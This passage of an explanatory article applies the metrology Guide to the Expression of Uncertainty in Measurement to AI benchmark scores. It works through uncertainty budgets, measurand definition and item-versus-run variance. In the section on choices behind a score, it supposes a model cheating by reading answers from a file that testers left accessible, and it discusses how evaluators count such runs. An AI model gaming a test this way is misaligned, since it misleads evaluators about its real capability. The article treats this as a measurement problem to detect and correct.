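# Uncertainty budgets for AI evaluation scores: applying the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement

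## The GUM and the terms it uses

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, gives the international procedure for stating how far a reader can trust a measured value. A laboratory that follows it lists the sources of uncertainty in a result, estimates a standard deviation for each, and combines them into one figure that it reports with the result. Metrologists (scientists who study measurement) wrote the GUM for quantities such as mass, length and voltage.

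AI evaluators could use the same procedure. A capability score is usually the proportion of items a model gets right on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In an invented example, a model attempts 400 items five times each, an automatic grader marks the 2,000 answers, and the average score is 0.700. The average would have been different with 400 other items of the same kind, a reworded prompt or a stricter grader. The score alone does not show how different, so a reader who sees a rival model at 0.715 cannot tell whether the gap is meaningful. National laboratories had much the same problem with each other's physical measurements in the 1970s.

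### How the GUM came about

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French name), the highest authority in metrology, recognized that laboratories had no agreed way of expressing uncertainty and asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to address the problem. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories and had received 21 replies by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted one accepted procedure for combining the components of uncertainty into a single total, but they did not agree on which.

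Experts from 11 national laboratories then met in October 1980 and produced Recommendation INC-1 (1980), the five short paragraphs on which the GUM is based. They grouped components of uncertainty by how they were estimated and advised against the phrase "systematic uncertainty". They asked for a complete list of components, with the method used to obtain each value. They recommended expressing every component as a standard deviation, combining the components by the ordinary rule for variances, and stating any factor used to multiply the total for a wider margin. This replaced a habit of treating "random" and "systematic" uncertainties as different in kind, with a separate rule for each and often a preference for overestimating.

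The CIPM approved the recommendation in 1981 and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to turn the outline into a manual. Seven international bodies endorsed the manual, and the version in use today is based on the 1995 printing. In 1997 those bodies set up the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which took over the text and reissued it with minor corrections as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Most metrologists cite it as JCGM 100:2008.

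Since 2017 the name GUM has covered a suite of documents. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) is Part 1, a short introduction that lists twelve parts, six of them still only planned at the time. The 2008 text remains the core. According to the minutes of JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025), the working group responsible for the text had found an inconsistency in how it handles strongly nonlinear models. A draft amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), followed that July. The inconsistency does not affect a plain accuracy score, which is an average and therefore linear.

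It is debatable whether a benchmark score is a measurement in the GUM's sense. The 2008 text is mainly about a "well-defined physical quantity" with an essentially unique value, which a benchmark score is not. But where a phenomenon can be represented only as a distribution of values, JCGM treats the quantities that describe the distribution as the things to be measured. A model that answers the same item differently on different attempts fits this well, and its expected accuracy is one such quantity. The 2023 introduction also extends measurement to the properties of virtual objects. However, JCGM defines measurement as a comparison with a measurement standard, and benchmark scores have no equivalent of the kilogram, to which a shop scale can be traced. The arithmetic below works without a standard, but comparing scores between laboratories is much harder.

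### Error and uncertainty

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, and specifying it properly takes work. Error is the difference between the result and the measurand's true value. The error is unknown because the true value is unknown, but uncertainty can be evaluated. JCGM defines uncertainty as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the result and what is known about how it was obtained.

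A score's error and its uncertainty can differ greatly in size. If the model in the example has a true expected accuracy of 0.699, the error of the 0.700 is only 0.001, yet the evaluator might rightly report an uncertainty thirty times larger, because the evaluator cannot tell from the data how close the score is to the true value. A score can also have a large error and a small stated uncertainty if the evaluator missed some effect.

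Metrologists traditionally split error into two parts. Random error changes from one observation to the next and tends to average out as observations accumulate. Systematic error stays the same when the measurement is repeated. Under the GUM's procedure, the measurer corrects the result for any recognized systematic effect that is large enough to matter, and includes doubt about the size of the correction in the uncertainty. The GUM's example is a voltmeter that slightly lowers the voltage across the resistor it is connected to. The measurer can calculate the shift from the impedances of the two devices and add it back, but knows those impedances only approximately.

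The same steps apply to a lenient grader. Suppose hand checks show that the automatic grader passes too many wrong answers. The evaluator subtracts the estimated excess from 0.700, and the remaining uncertainty is about how much to subtract. Except in very special circumstances, JCGM advises against leaving the score alone and widening the margin to cover the leniency. Doing so would give the reader a score known to be too high, inside an interval centred on the wrong value.

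The uncertainty does not account for every error. If a tenth of the items had leaked into the model's training data and nobody noticed, the score would be too high and the calculation would not reflect it. The uncertainty also excludes blunders, such as scoring the wrong file.

The wording of the definition of measurement uncertainty is still in dispute. In its 2023 introduction, JCGM describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. The committee's second working group, which maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, had not accepted that wording by January 2025, and JCGM planned a public webinar to seek agreement. The dispute makes little difference to an uncertainty budget, because both sides express uncertainty as a standard deviation.

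### Type A and Type B

A standard uncertainty, written u, is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation gets it from a statistical analysis of repeated observations. A Type B evaluation gets it from anything else, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate, or a reasoned judgement about how far off a value could be.

The letters "A" and "B" indicate how someone evaluated an uncertainty component. They do not mean "random" and "systematic", though they are easy to misread that way. JCGM adds that the letters are for convenience only and mark no difference in the nature of the components.

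Two examples from AI evaluation show that a Type A evaluation can apply to a systematic effect and a Type B evaluation to a random one. Suppose an evaluator marks 200 answers by hand, estimates the grader's error rate from that sample, and uses it to correct the score. The uncertainty evaluation is Type A because it uses statistics from repeated observations. But the effect is systematic, because every score that uses the correction shares any error in it, and running the model a hundred more times will not average that error away. Now suppose a tester can do only one run and borrows the run-to-run spread from earlier tests of a similar model. That is a Type B evaluation of a random effect. The first example also shows the problem with classifying the uncertainty components themselves as random or systematic. Chance variation in the 200 hand-marked answers was random when the evaluator estimated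 the error rate, but became a fixed offset once the estimate was used to correct a score.

A Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, because a standard deviation from a handful of observations is itself a rough estimate. For normally distributed data, JCGM puts the relative uncertainty of such an estimate at 24 percent with ten observations and 36 percent with five. A tester with only five runs may therefore get a better estimate of the spread from dozens of earlier tests. Some statisticians object that combining the two types puts measured frequencies and degrees of belief into one sum, which JCGM openly accepts.

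### The arithmetic

For a Type A evaluation, take n independent observations q₁, q₂, … qₙ made under the same conditions. The best estimate is their mean:

q̄ = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

The spread of the single observations around the mean gives the experimental variance, whose square root s(q) is their standard deviation:

s²(q) = [(q₁ − q̄)² + (q₂ − q̄)² + … + (qₙ − q̄)²] / (n − 1)

The mean is steadier than any single observation, and its standard deviation is smaller by the square root of n:

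s(q̄) = s(q) / √n

In one of the GUM's examples, twenty temperature readings average 100.14 °C with a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.49 / √20, or 0.33 °C.

Independence matters for AI scores because repeated attempts at one item tend to succeed or fail together. The 2,000 marks in the example come from five attempts at each of 400 items, so dividing by √2,000 gives too small an uncertainty for conclusions about questions beyond those 400.

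Most results depend on several inputs, so the next step is a measurement model: an equation or algorithm y = f(x₁, x₂, … x_N) that turns the inputs, corrections included, into the reported value. Each input has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ) and a sensitivity coefficient cᵢ, which is how much y changes per unit change in that input. The combined standard uncertainty is the root of the sum of squares:

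u_c(y) = √[ (c₁u(x₁))² + (c₂u(x₂))² + … + (c_N u(x_N))² ]

The formula uses squares because the variances of independent quantities add. Independent deviations partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty is smaller than the sum of the individual uncertainties. The formula applies when the model is close to linear and the inputs are uncorrelated. Correlated inputs require extra terms.

The GUM gives the example of a digital voltmeter used on its 1-volt range 20 months after calibration. Repeated readings of a voltage average 0.928571 V, and their scatter gives the average a standard uncertainty of 12 microvolts (µV), by a Type A evaluation. All the readings would share any drift since calibration, so it would not appear in their scatter. To account for it, the measurer uses the manufacturer's specification, which gives the accuracy as within 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of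 the range. That is 13 µV plus 2 µV, so the voltmeter may be off by up to 15 µV either way. With no reason to favour any value within those limits, the measurer treats them all as equally likely. The standard deviation of such a flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3, which gives a standard uncertainty of 8.7 µV, by a Type B evaluation.

The model is simply the average reading plus a correction for the instrument, which has a best estimate of zero. Both sensitivity coefficients are 1. So the combined standard uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²) = √219, or about 15 µV. (That the manufacturer's limit is also 15 µV is a coincidence.)

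Taking four times as many readings would halve the 12 µV to 6 µV and reduce the total to about 10.5 µV. Further readings would help less and less, and could never bring the total below 8.7 µV. Repeated runs of an AI model have the same kind of limit when every run uses the same prompt and grader.

The GUM defines an expanded uncertainty, U = k × u_c, for users who need an interval rather than a standard deviation, for instance where safety or a regulation is at stake. The coverage factor k usually lies between 2 and 3. With k = 2, the voltmeter result becomes 0.928571 V ± 0.000030 V. If the distribution is roughly normal and there are enough data behind u_c, an interval with k = 2 has a level of confidence of about 95 percent, and one with k = 3 about 99 percent. JCGM notes that multiplying by a constant provides no new information. A report must always state k, because otherwise a reader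 who sees a score of "0.700 ± 0.03" cannot tell whether 0.03 is one standard deviation or two.

### The budget table

An uncertainty budget is a table of the components of a measurement's uncertainty. Its columns cover what JCGM asks a detailed report to include: each component, the method used to evaluate it, its standard uncertainty and, where useful, its sensitivity coefficient. The table often also includes degrees of freedom, which indicate how much data each figure is based on. The voltmeter's budget has two component rows.

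| Source | Evaluation | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution cᵢ × u(xᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of repeated readings | Type A | 12 µV | 1 | 12 µV |
| Instrument accuracy | Type B, manufacturer's specification | 8.7 µV | 1 | 8.7 µV |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | | | | **15 µV** |

A budget for the AI score needs five. Most have a recognizable ancestor in the GUM's list of common sources of uncertainty.

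- Item selection: the 400 items are one sample of the questions that the benchmark's makers could have written, and the sample may not be representative.
- Run-to-run sampling: language models usually pick their words partly at random, so results vary under apparently identical conditions.
- Prompt wording: unless the measurand fixes the exact wording, its definition is incomplete, much like the length of a steel bar, to the micrometre, with no temperature given.
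- Grader error: the old counterpart is personal bias in reading a dial.
- Harness differences: the harness is the software that presents items to the model, supplies its tools, manages its context and collects its answers. It plays roughly the part that room temperature plays in a laboratory.

| Source | Evaluation (A or B, and basis) | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution cᵢ × u(xᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
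| Item selection | | | | |
| Run-to-run sampling | | | | |
| Prompt wording | | | | |
| Grader error | | | | |
| Harness differences | | | | |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | | | | |
| **Expanded uncertainty (k = …)** | | | | |

It is easy to leave a source that matters out of an uncertainty budget, which JCGM says can make results incompatible and lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets a specification. It is also easy to count an effect twice. If each of the five runs used a differently worded prompt, the run-to-run spread already contains some of the effect of wording, and a full separate entry for wording would inflate the total. Small components have little effect on the total because the contributions add as squares. A component one-fifth the size of the largest raises the total by at most 2 percent.

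A row can also be zero by definition. If an evaluator claims only that the model has a certain accuracy on these 400 items, item selection adds no uncertainty, because the claim doesn't extend to other items. The same row may be the largest in the table when the claim is about the model's ability at that kind of task.

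## Deciding what quantity the score estimates

Under the JCGM's Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, a measurement begins by specifying the measurand (the quantity to be measured), the method and the procedure. AI evaluators can easily skip this step, because the software prints a score even if no one has specified what it estimates. But a score of 0.700 could estimate several quantities, and its uncertainty depends on which one the evaluator means.

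### How much the definition has to include

JCGM's example is a steel bar about one metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for measuring to the millimetre, but measuring to the micrometre (µm) also requires stating the temperature and air pressure at which the length applies, for instance 25 °C and 101,325 pascals, and perhaps how the bar rests on its supports. A metre of steel grows by roughly 11.5 µm per degree Celsius, so a length given to the micrometre is ambiguous without a temperature. The accuracy wanted determines how much detail the definition needs to make the value unique for practical purposes.

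An incomplete definition adds uncertainty, which metrologists call definitional uncertainty. Suppose a customer asks for the length "at room temperature", which could mean anything from 18 to 24 °C. Over that range the length changes by 69 µm, or about 35 µm either side of the middle. If every temperature in the range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 35/√3, or about 20 µm. A better instrument would not reduce this uncertainty. The measurer can either get the customer to name a temperature or include the 20 µm in the uncertainty budget.

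Two evaluators can both report "the model's accuracy on the benchmark" but measure different quantities. Suppose one asks the model for the answer alone and gets 0.68, while the other asks it to reason first and gets 0.72. Neither has made a mistake, and more runs would not make their scores agree. The gap matters to a reader comparing 0.700 with a rival model's 0.715, though not to one who only wants to know whether the model beats random guessing.

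In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint auditing the public evidence behind AI forecasts, Costa (2026) writes a score as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing resources allowed, the judge and the date. The version can matter, for example, in estimates by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time and has revised its test suite. For seven systems measured on both versions, Costa fitted the new results against the old on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206 (95 percent interval 1.021 to 1.390). On that fit, if one system's result was twice another's on the old version, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Seven systems is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to 1, the slope at which the ratios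 would be unchanged. Still, it would be unwise to quote such a result without the version.

### The choices behind a capability score

Clinical trial statisticians have a similar concept, the estimand, which is the quantity a study sets out to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024) adapt it to AI in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. They require an evaluator to specify the population of interest, how to obtain and handle the data, the metric, and how to aggregate it.

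In their language-model example, the ranking of two models depends on the population of questions. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88 percent of the easy questions and 36 percent of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80 and 45 percent. Llama has the higher average if more than about 53 percent of the questions are easy, and otherwise Mistral does. Nobody had specified the mix, so there was no definite answer to which model is better at following formats.

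For a capability score, the evaluator has to settle at least the following questions. Each one leads to a condition stated with the result, a source of uncertainty in the budget, or a bias to correct.

**These items, or items like them?** Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers item i correctly under the stated conditions. For a benchmark of 400 items there are two candidate measurands:

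benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀₀) / 400

generalized accuracy = the average of p over the whole population of items that the benchmark represents

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formally defines benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The same score of 0.700 can estimate either, but NIST's summary of that work, *New Report* (2026), notes that generalized accuracy needs a wider interval and that evaluators may not make clear which one they are reporting. The choice of items is a source of uncertainty only for generalized accuracy, because benchmark accuracy is conditional on a stated list of items.

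JCGM describes the same distinction for materials. If a laboratory takes repeated readings on one sample but the measurand is a property of the material, the readings are not independent repetitions of the whole measurement, so the laboratory must add an uncertainty component for differences between samples. Likewise, five runs on the same 400 items are five readings of one sample.

The population also needs a description. Binette and Reiter suggest defining it through templates or a model that generates questions, so that an evaluator can draw items at random. Benchmark makers rarely do this. If they collected questions wherever they could find them, the population is defined only loosely, as "items like these", and generalized accuracy retains some definitional uncertainty.

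A score can estimate a model's performance with one named prompt, its average over reasonable prompt wordings, or its performance with the best prompt. With one named prompt, the wording is a stated condition and adds no uncertainty. With the average, wording is a source of uncertainty because the evaluator has tried only one or a few. Binette and Reiter cite work in which models changed rank between prompt templates that a fluent reader would consider equivalent. The best prompt is the natural choice when the evaluator wants to know what a model could do with a skilled user, for instance in a test for dangerous capabilities. A score from one ordinary prompt is then biased low, and the evaluator should either correct it or present it as a lower bound. Picking the best of several prompts on the same items used for the score biases it high.

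The definition should specify whether the score is for a named harness or for any reasonable one. "Accuracy in version 2.1 of this harness, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per item" makes the harness a condition. "Accuracy of the model" suggests that any competent harness would do, so the uncertainty budget should include differences between harnesses. Costa points out that a score at one fixed resource budget can understate a system's performance or change how several systems rank, so the definition should also include the token limit.

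The evaluator has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. Suppose that in 20 of the 2,000 attempts the model finds the answer in a file that the testers left accessible, and the grader passes all 20. The evaluator could count them as successes (1,400 of 2,000, or 0.700), count them as failures (1,380 of 2,000, or 0.690), or leave them out (1,380 of 1,980, or 0.697). More data can't determine which rule is right, because each defines a different quantity, so the evaluator has to state the rule as a condition of the measurement. If cheating counts as failure, any cheating that reviewers miss biases the score upward, and the evaluator should estimate and correct that bias if there is any basis for doing so. METR has found a case where the treatment of cheating had a large effect on the result.

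The measurand depends on who or what decides that an answer is correct. Binette and Reiter discuss an evaluation, which Binette had run with other colleagues, of a system that grouped patents by inventor. To save time, the annotators started from the system's own groupings and fixed what looked wrong, which favoured the system. Binette and Reiter argue that the evaluators should have said that they were estimating how far the system's output was from a corrected version of itself. An evaluator with an automatic grader could likewise define the measurand as "the proportion of answers that this grader accepts". The grader is then a condition of the measurement, and its mistakes are left out of the uncertainty budget. This definition is honest but rarely useful, because most readers want to know how often the answers are right, and for them the grader's leniency is a bias to correct.

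### A measurement model for the example

In the invented example, the measurand is the expected proportion of answers that a careful expert would mark correct. It covers the population of questions that the 400 items represent, averages over reasonable prompt wordings and harnesses, and counts cheating as failure. Reviewers read the transcripts and found no cheating. The evaluator used one prompt and one harness, and the automatic grader passed 1,400 of the 2,000 answers.

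The model starts from the raw score S and adds a correction for each difference between what the evaluator did and what the definition asks for:

Y = S + δ_G + δ_R + δ_I + δ_P + δ_H

Here Y is the measurand, and the subscripts stand for grader, runs, items, prompt and harness. Adding δ_G turns the proportion of answers that the grader passed into the proportion that were correct. Adding δ_R turns that into the proportion expected over infinitely many runs, which is the benchmark accuracy for this prompt and harness. Adding δ_I gives the generalized accuracy for the same prompt and harness. The last two corrections replace the single prompt and harness with averages over prompts and harnesses.

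Nobody knows the exact value of any δ. Four have a best estimate of zero, because the evaluator has no reason to think that the runs, items, prompt or harness favoured the model. Each still has a standard uncertainty, as the voltmeter's correction did.

| Input | Best estimate | Closest entries in the GUM's list of sources |
|---|---|---|
| S, raw score | 0.700 | Finite resolution |
| δ_G, grader | From hand-marked answers | Personal bias in reading an instrument; inexact reference materials, if the answer key has errors |
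| δ_R, runs | 0 | Variation in repeated observations under apparently identical conditions |
| δ_I, items | 0 | Nonrepresentative sampling |
| δ_P, prompt | 0 | Imperfect realization of the definition |
| δ_H, harness | 0 | Inadequate knowledge of the effects of environmental conditions |

The measurand now specifies an average over wordings, so the choice of prompt no longer leaves its definition incomplete. Using only one wording carries out that definition imperfectly.

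Finite resolution is negligible here because rounding to three decimals gives a standard uncertainty of 0.29 of a unit in the last digit, or about 0.0003. Two other entries on JCGM's list could still matter. One is values taken from outside sources, such as a grader's error rate from another study. The other is the assumptions built into the method, including the assumption that the corrections add up, which would fail if a change of wording mattered more in one harness than in another. JCGM expects the measurer to revise a measurement model when the data show that it is not good enough. For example, if the provider updated the AI model halfway through the test, the equation would need another term for the date.

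Every sensitivity coefficient in this model is 1 because the equation is a sum. A grader correction that handles both wrong passes and wrong failures involves division, so its inputs have coefficients other than 1.

The 2,000 marks provide information about only two of the five corrections, δ_R and δ_I. The others need hand marking, further experiments, or a Type B evaluation. An evaluator who lacks the resources for these can make a narrower claim, such as "benchmark accuracy with this prompt and harness". The measurement model then stops after δ_R, and the last three corrections drop out.

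Some benchmark makers already publish part of such a list. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists prompt sampling, evaluator error and variation in responses to the same prompt as the major sources of scoring uncertainty. These correspond to δ_I, δ_G and δ_R, since its "prompts" are what this example calls items. It does not list the harness or the wording of instructions as major sources, which makes sense if the benchmark fixes both as conditions.

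### Whether the GUM applies to AI scores

One could object that this procedure is borrowed from physics and that the 2008 text mainly covers quantities with an essentially unique value, which AI evaluations don't measure. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives four reasons why AI is harder to measure than length or temperature: it has many poorly defined, overlapping attributes, systems change over time, evaluators must infer most attributes from indirect signs, and performance depends heavily on context.

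Context and change over time are the two easier issues to answer. A steel bar's length also depends on context, so the measurer states the temperature. JCGM asks only that the value be unique at the accuracy required, and a sufficiently detailed definition can make an accuracy score meet that standard. A fixed version of a model does not change between runs, but a model behind a company's interface may, which is a good reason to record the date.

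Perrier's other two reasons are strong objections to a claim like "the model's reasoning ability is 0.700". They are much weaker objections to "the model's expected accuracy on this population of questions is 0.700", because expected accuracy is a proportion with a clear meaning. So the GUM can apply to the score even where it does not apply to the capability the score is named after.

The harder objection is the lack of a measurement standard, which, as JCGM explains, connects the result to the relevant unit. For an AI score, the difficulty is deciding which answers to count as correct, not the unit, since a proportion is one count divided by another. The answer key and the grader determine which answers count, and no outside authority has checked them against a common reference.

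The GUM has two useful precedents. One is a worked example on hardness, which has no unit independent of the method used to test it. Laboratories measure it on a reference scale and still evaluate the uncertainty. The other concerns a voltage standard that a laboratory calibrates against a more fundamental reference. The result has a relative uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻⁸ when expressed in terms of the reference's agreed value, but 4 × 10⁻⁷ when expressed in volts, because the agreed value is itself uncertain in volts. JCGM comments that the first version in effect redefines the measurand as a ratio to the adopted standard. Similarly, a benchmark score can have a small uncertainty relative to the benchmark's own answer key, but that uncertainty doesn't cover how the key compares with other keys. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the reference machines that hardness laboratories use to settle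 such questions.

JCGM also takes a deliberately broad view of measurement. The 2008 text covers results that are conceptual or based on hypothetical data, and the 2023 introduction includes processes that are essentially computational. This view probably also includes counting a program's correct answers. So the objection shows only that AI scores lack traceability, an unbroken link to a shared standard.

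The GUM has a gap close to this subject because it does not cover nominal properties, which are categories with no natural order, such as blood groups. They have no average or standard deviation, so a standard uncertainty makes no sense for them, and metrologists disagree about whether the word "measurement" applies to them at all. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national metrology institute, examines this gap for models whose outputs are nominal properties, such as types of land cover in satellite data or heart rhythms with and without atrial fibrillation.

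They propose reporting a probability for each class and summarizing the uncertainty from that set. The set serves the same purpose as a probability density for an ordinary quantity, and a later calculation can use it as an input. They note that the GUM can in principle already handle models that predict numbers.

The GUM's methods apply to the proportion correct, which is a quantity with a true zero, but not directly to the properties of a single answer, such as "Option B" or "correct", which are nominal. The evaluator can code correct as 1 and incorrect as 0. If a grader gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, that answer has an expected value of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. The evaluator can then average over answers as usual, provided that the grader's probabilities are reliable.

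However, Bilson and colleagues use the model as an instrument for learning about land or hearts, and ask how far to trust each reading, whereas a capability evaluation measures the model itself. The example's budget concerns one finished model, so it excludes two of the sources of uncertainty they list, the choice of model and the fitting of its parameters.

### Whether the items test the named capability

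No row in the budget covers the possibility that the items test something other than the capability the benchmark is named after. Suppose the 400 items are multiple-choice chemistry questions, and a model can answer many of them by ruling out implausible options. The score might be a poor guide to how well the model does chemistry, even if it is an excellent estimate of generalized accuracy on such questions. Adding 4,000 questions of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not make the score a better measure of chemistry ability.

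Whether a score measures the intended quantity is a question of construct validity. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, define validity as how well a tool measures what it is claimed to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) assesses validity separately from accuracy and precision. A safety benchmark might measure very precisely how often a model refuses harmful requests, while the link between refusals and actual harm remains an assumption. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a score supports its intended interpretation only if certain conditions hold, including that the test data are independent of the model.

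An evaluator could include validity as a Type B component only with some basis for estimating how far accuracy on the items might be from the capability, on the same scale. For a grader's leniency, that basis exists because someone can mark a sample by hand. For "chemistry ability", there is usually no agreed population of tasks and no better measurement to compare with, so any number would be a guess. Evidence of validity has to come from other studies. Costa recommends defining the capability in advance, checking whether different tests of it agree, and looking at how individual items fail.

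## Item selection and run-to-run sampling

In the example, a Type A evaluation of the scatter in the 2,000 marks gives standard uncertainties for two corrections in the measurement model, δ_R (runs) and δ_I (items).

*Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994), which condenses the GUM for laboratory staff, lists analysis of variance among the Type A methods. Analysis of variance splits the scatter in results into parts with different causes. ISO's *Measurement uncertainty for metrological applications* (2005) adds it to the GUM's framework to handle nested experiments, in which every observation belongs to a group. An evaluation with five runs on each of 400 items is nested, with the runs grouped by item.

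### Splitting the variance

As before, pᵢ is the probability that the model answers item i correctly. A single mark on that item is 1 or 0, with mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This variance is zero if the model always passes or always fails, and at most 0.25, when it passes half the time. The items also differ from each other in pᵢ. For a random run on a random item, the law of total variance says that the two parts add:

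Var(mark) = σ_B² + σ_W²

Here σ_B² is the variance of pᵢ between items, and σ_W² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within items. Averaging r runs of an item divides σ_W² by r but leaves σ_B² alone, because all the runs share the same pᵢ. Averaging n independent items then divides everything by n:

u²(generalized accuracy) = (σ_B² + σ_W²/r) / n

u²(benchmark accuracy) = σ_W² / (n × r)

The second formula has no σ_B² because benchmark accuracy concerns these items only.

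Suppose the 1,400 passes in the example fall as follows.

| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 72 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 218 |

The evaluator first computes the variance of the five marks on each item, dividing by r − 1. It is 0.20 for an item with one or four passes, 0.30 for an item with two or three, and zero for the rest. The average over all items is σ_W² = (80 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.30) / 400 = 0.0625. The variance of the 400 item means is 0.16. Run noise accounts for 0.0625/5 = 0.0125 of that, and the remaining 0.1475 is σ_B². As a check, 0.1475 + 0.0625 = 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of any yes/no mark with a mean of 0.7.

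The standard uncertainty is therefore √(0.16/400) = 0.020 for generalized accuracy and √(0.0625/2,000) = 0.0056 for benchmark accuracy. The claim in the example is about generalized accuracy, so both rows of the budget apply.

| Source | Evaluation | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item selection | Type A, variance of item means less run noise | 0.0192 | 1 | 0.0192 |
| Run-to-run sampling | Type A, variance of marks within items | 0.0056 | 1 | 0.0056 |
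| Both together | | | | 0.020 |

With k = 2, these two rows alone give 0.70 ± 0.04.

NIST's *Analysis*, a handbook page on check standards (objects that a laboratory measures repeatedly to monitor its process), uses the same layout, with days in place of items and repetitions in place of runs. According to the page, a standard deviation with fewer than ten degrees of freedom is unreliable, but pooling over many days fixes this. Five runs of one item give four degrees of freedom, so 400 items give 1,600, and five runs per item are enough to estimate σ_W² well.

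Two runs are enough to estimate σ_W² if there are many items. The chance that two runs of an item disagree is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so σ_W² is half the proportion of items that flip. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, happens to include such a pair of runs. Two of its configurations differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts were two runs of the same setup. Between them, 113 of 980 tasks flipped, giving a σ_W² of about 0.058. With another model, 104 of 820 flipped, giving about 0.063, almost exactly the invented figure.

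### More runs or more items

More runs soon stop helping with generalized accuracy. The table applies the two formulas to different designs, keeping the example's variances.

| Items × runs | Calls | u, generalized accuracy | u, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 0.0229 | 0.0125 |
| 400 × 5 | 2,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0056 |
| 400 × 50 | 20,000 | 0.0193 | 0.0018 |
| 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0056 |

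Running the 400 items five times instead of once reduces the generalized uncertainty by only an eighth, and fifty runs reduce it only slightly more. Using the same 2,000 calls on 2,000 different items nearly halves the five-run uncertainty, to 0.0102. An evaluator who treats the five runs of 400 items as 2,000 independent answers would also calculate 0.0102, but this is wrong because two attempts at the same item have a correlation of 0.1475/0.21, or 0.70. The 2,000 answers therefore carry about as much information on generalized accuracy as 525 independent ones.

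If new items cost nothing, one run per item is best, but somebody usually has to write and check them. If a new item costs as much as C calls to the model, the best number of runs per item is √(C × σ_W²/σ_B²). In the example, five runs would be best if an item cost about as much as 60 calls. Even an evaluator with plenty of items should repeat a few hundred of them, because σ_W² and σ_B² cannot be estimated separately from a single run per item.

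How much variance comes from item selection and how much from run-to-run sampling depends on the model and the tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model got full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on six in no run, and on the other two in four of the five runs. These counts give a full-credit score of 87.2 percent, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points for accuracy on these 50 tasks and 4.6 points for accuracy on similar tasks. The published score, which includes partial credit, is 90.82 ± 1.79 percent, where 1.79 is the standard deviation between runs. This standard deviation greatly understates the uncertainty about the model's skill at computer tasks in general, because it leaves out the variance from item selection.

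By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding evaluation five times with GLM-5.1, which the evaluators picked as a mid-range model likely to be inconsistent. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. A value of σ_W² borrowed from a different model could therefore be badly wrong.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is counting run noise twice. Standard software divides the standard deviation of the item means by √n, which gives 0.020 in the example. That figure already includes the run noise, just as the day-to-day standard deviation in NIST's handbook includes the scatter of the repetitions. Adding a separate row of 0.0056 raises the total only to 0.0208. With one run per item, however, the figure of 0.0229 already includes run noise of 0.0125, and adding it again gives 0.0261, which is 14 percent too high. The evaluator should either subtract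 the run noise first, as in the budget above, or merge the two rows into one of 0.020.

Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet for analytical chemists, explains that a standard deviation sometimes needs dividing by the square root of the number of measurements and sometimes applies unchanged. In the example, whole-benchmark scores should vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0125, which is the run-to-run uncertainty of a score from one run. For the average of five runs, it is 0.0125/√5, or 0.0056.

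Run totals can also be used to check the formula's assumption that noise is independent across items. If a server fault spoils a whole batch of answers, the totals will vary more than σ_W² predicts. In *WatchPoint*, one project's pass rate fell from 60 to 25 percent between identical runs, which may mean that its tasks failed together, although it was the worst of 41 projects. The check is crude with few runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight coding agents three times each and found standard deviations between rounds of 0.6 to 3.9 points. Part of that range is probably due to estimating each standard deviation from only three runs.

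Some benchmarks draw their items in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so they are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied a correction from the social sciences called the clustered standard error. It adds a term for every pair of different items i and j in the same group:

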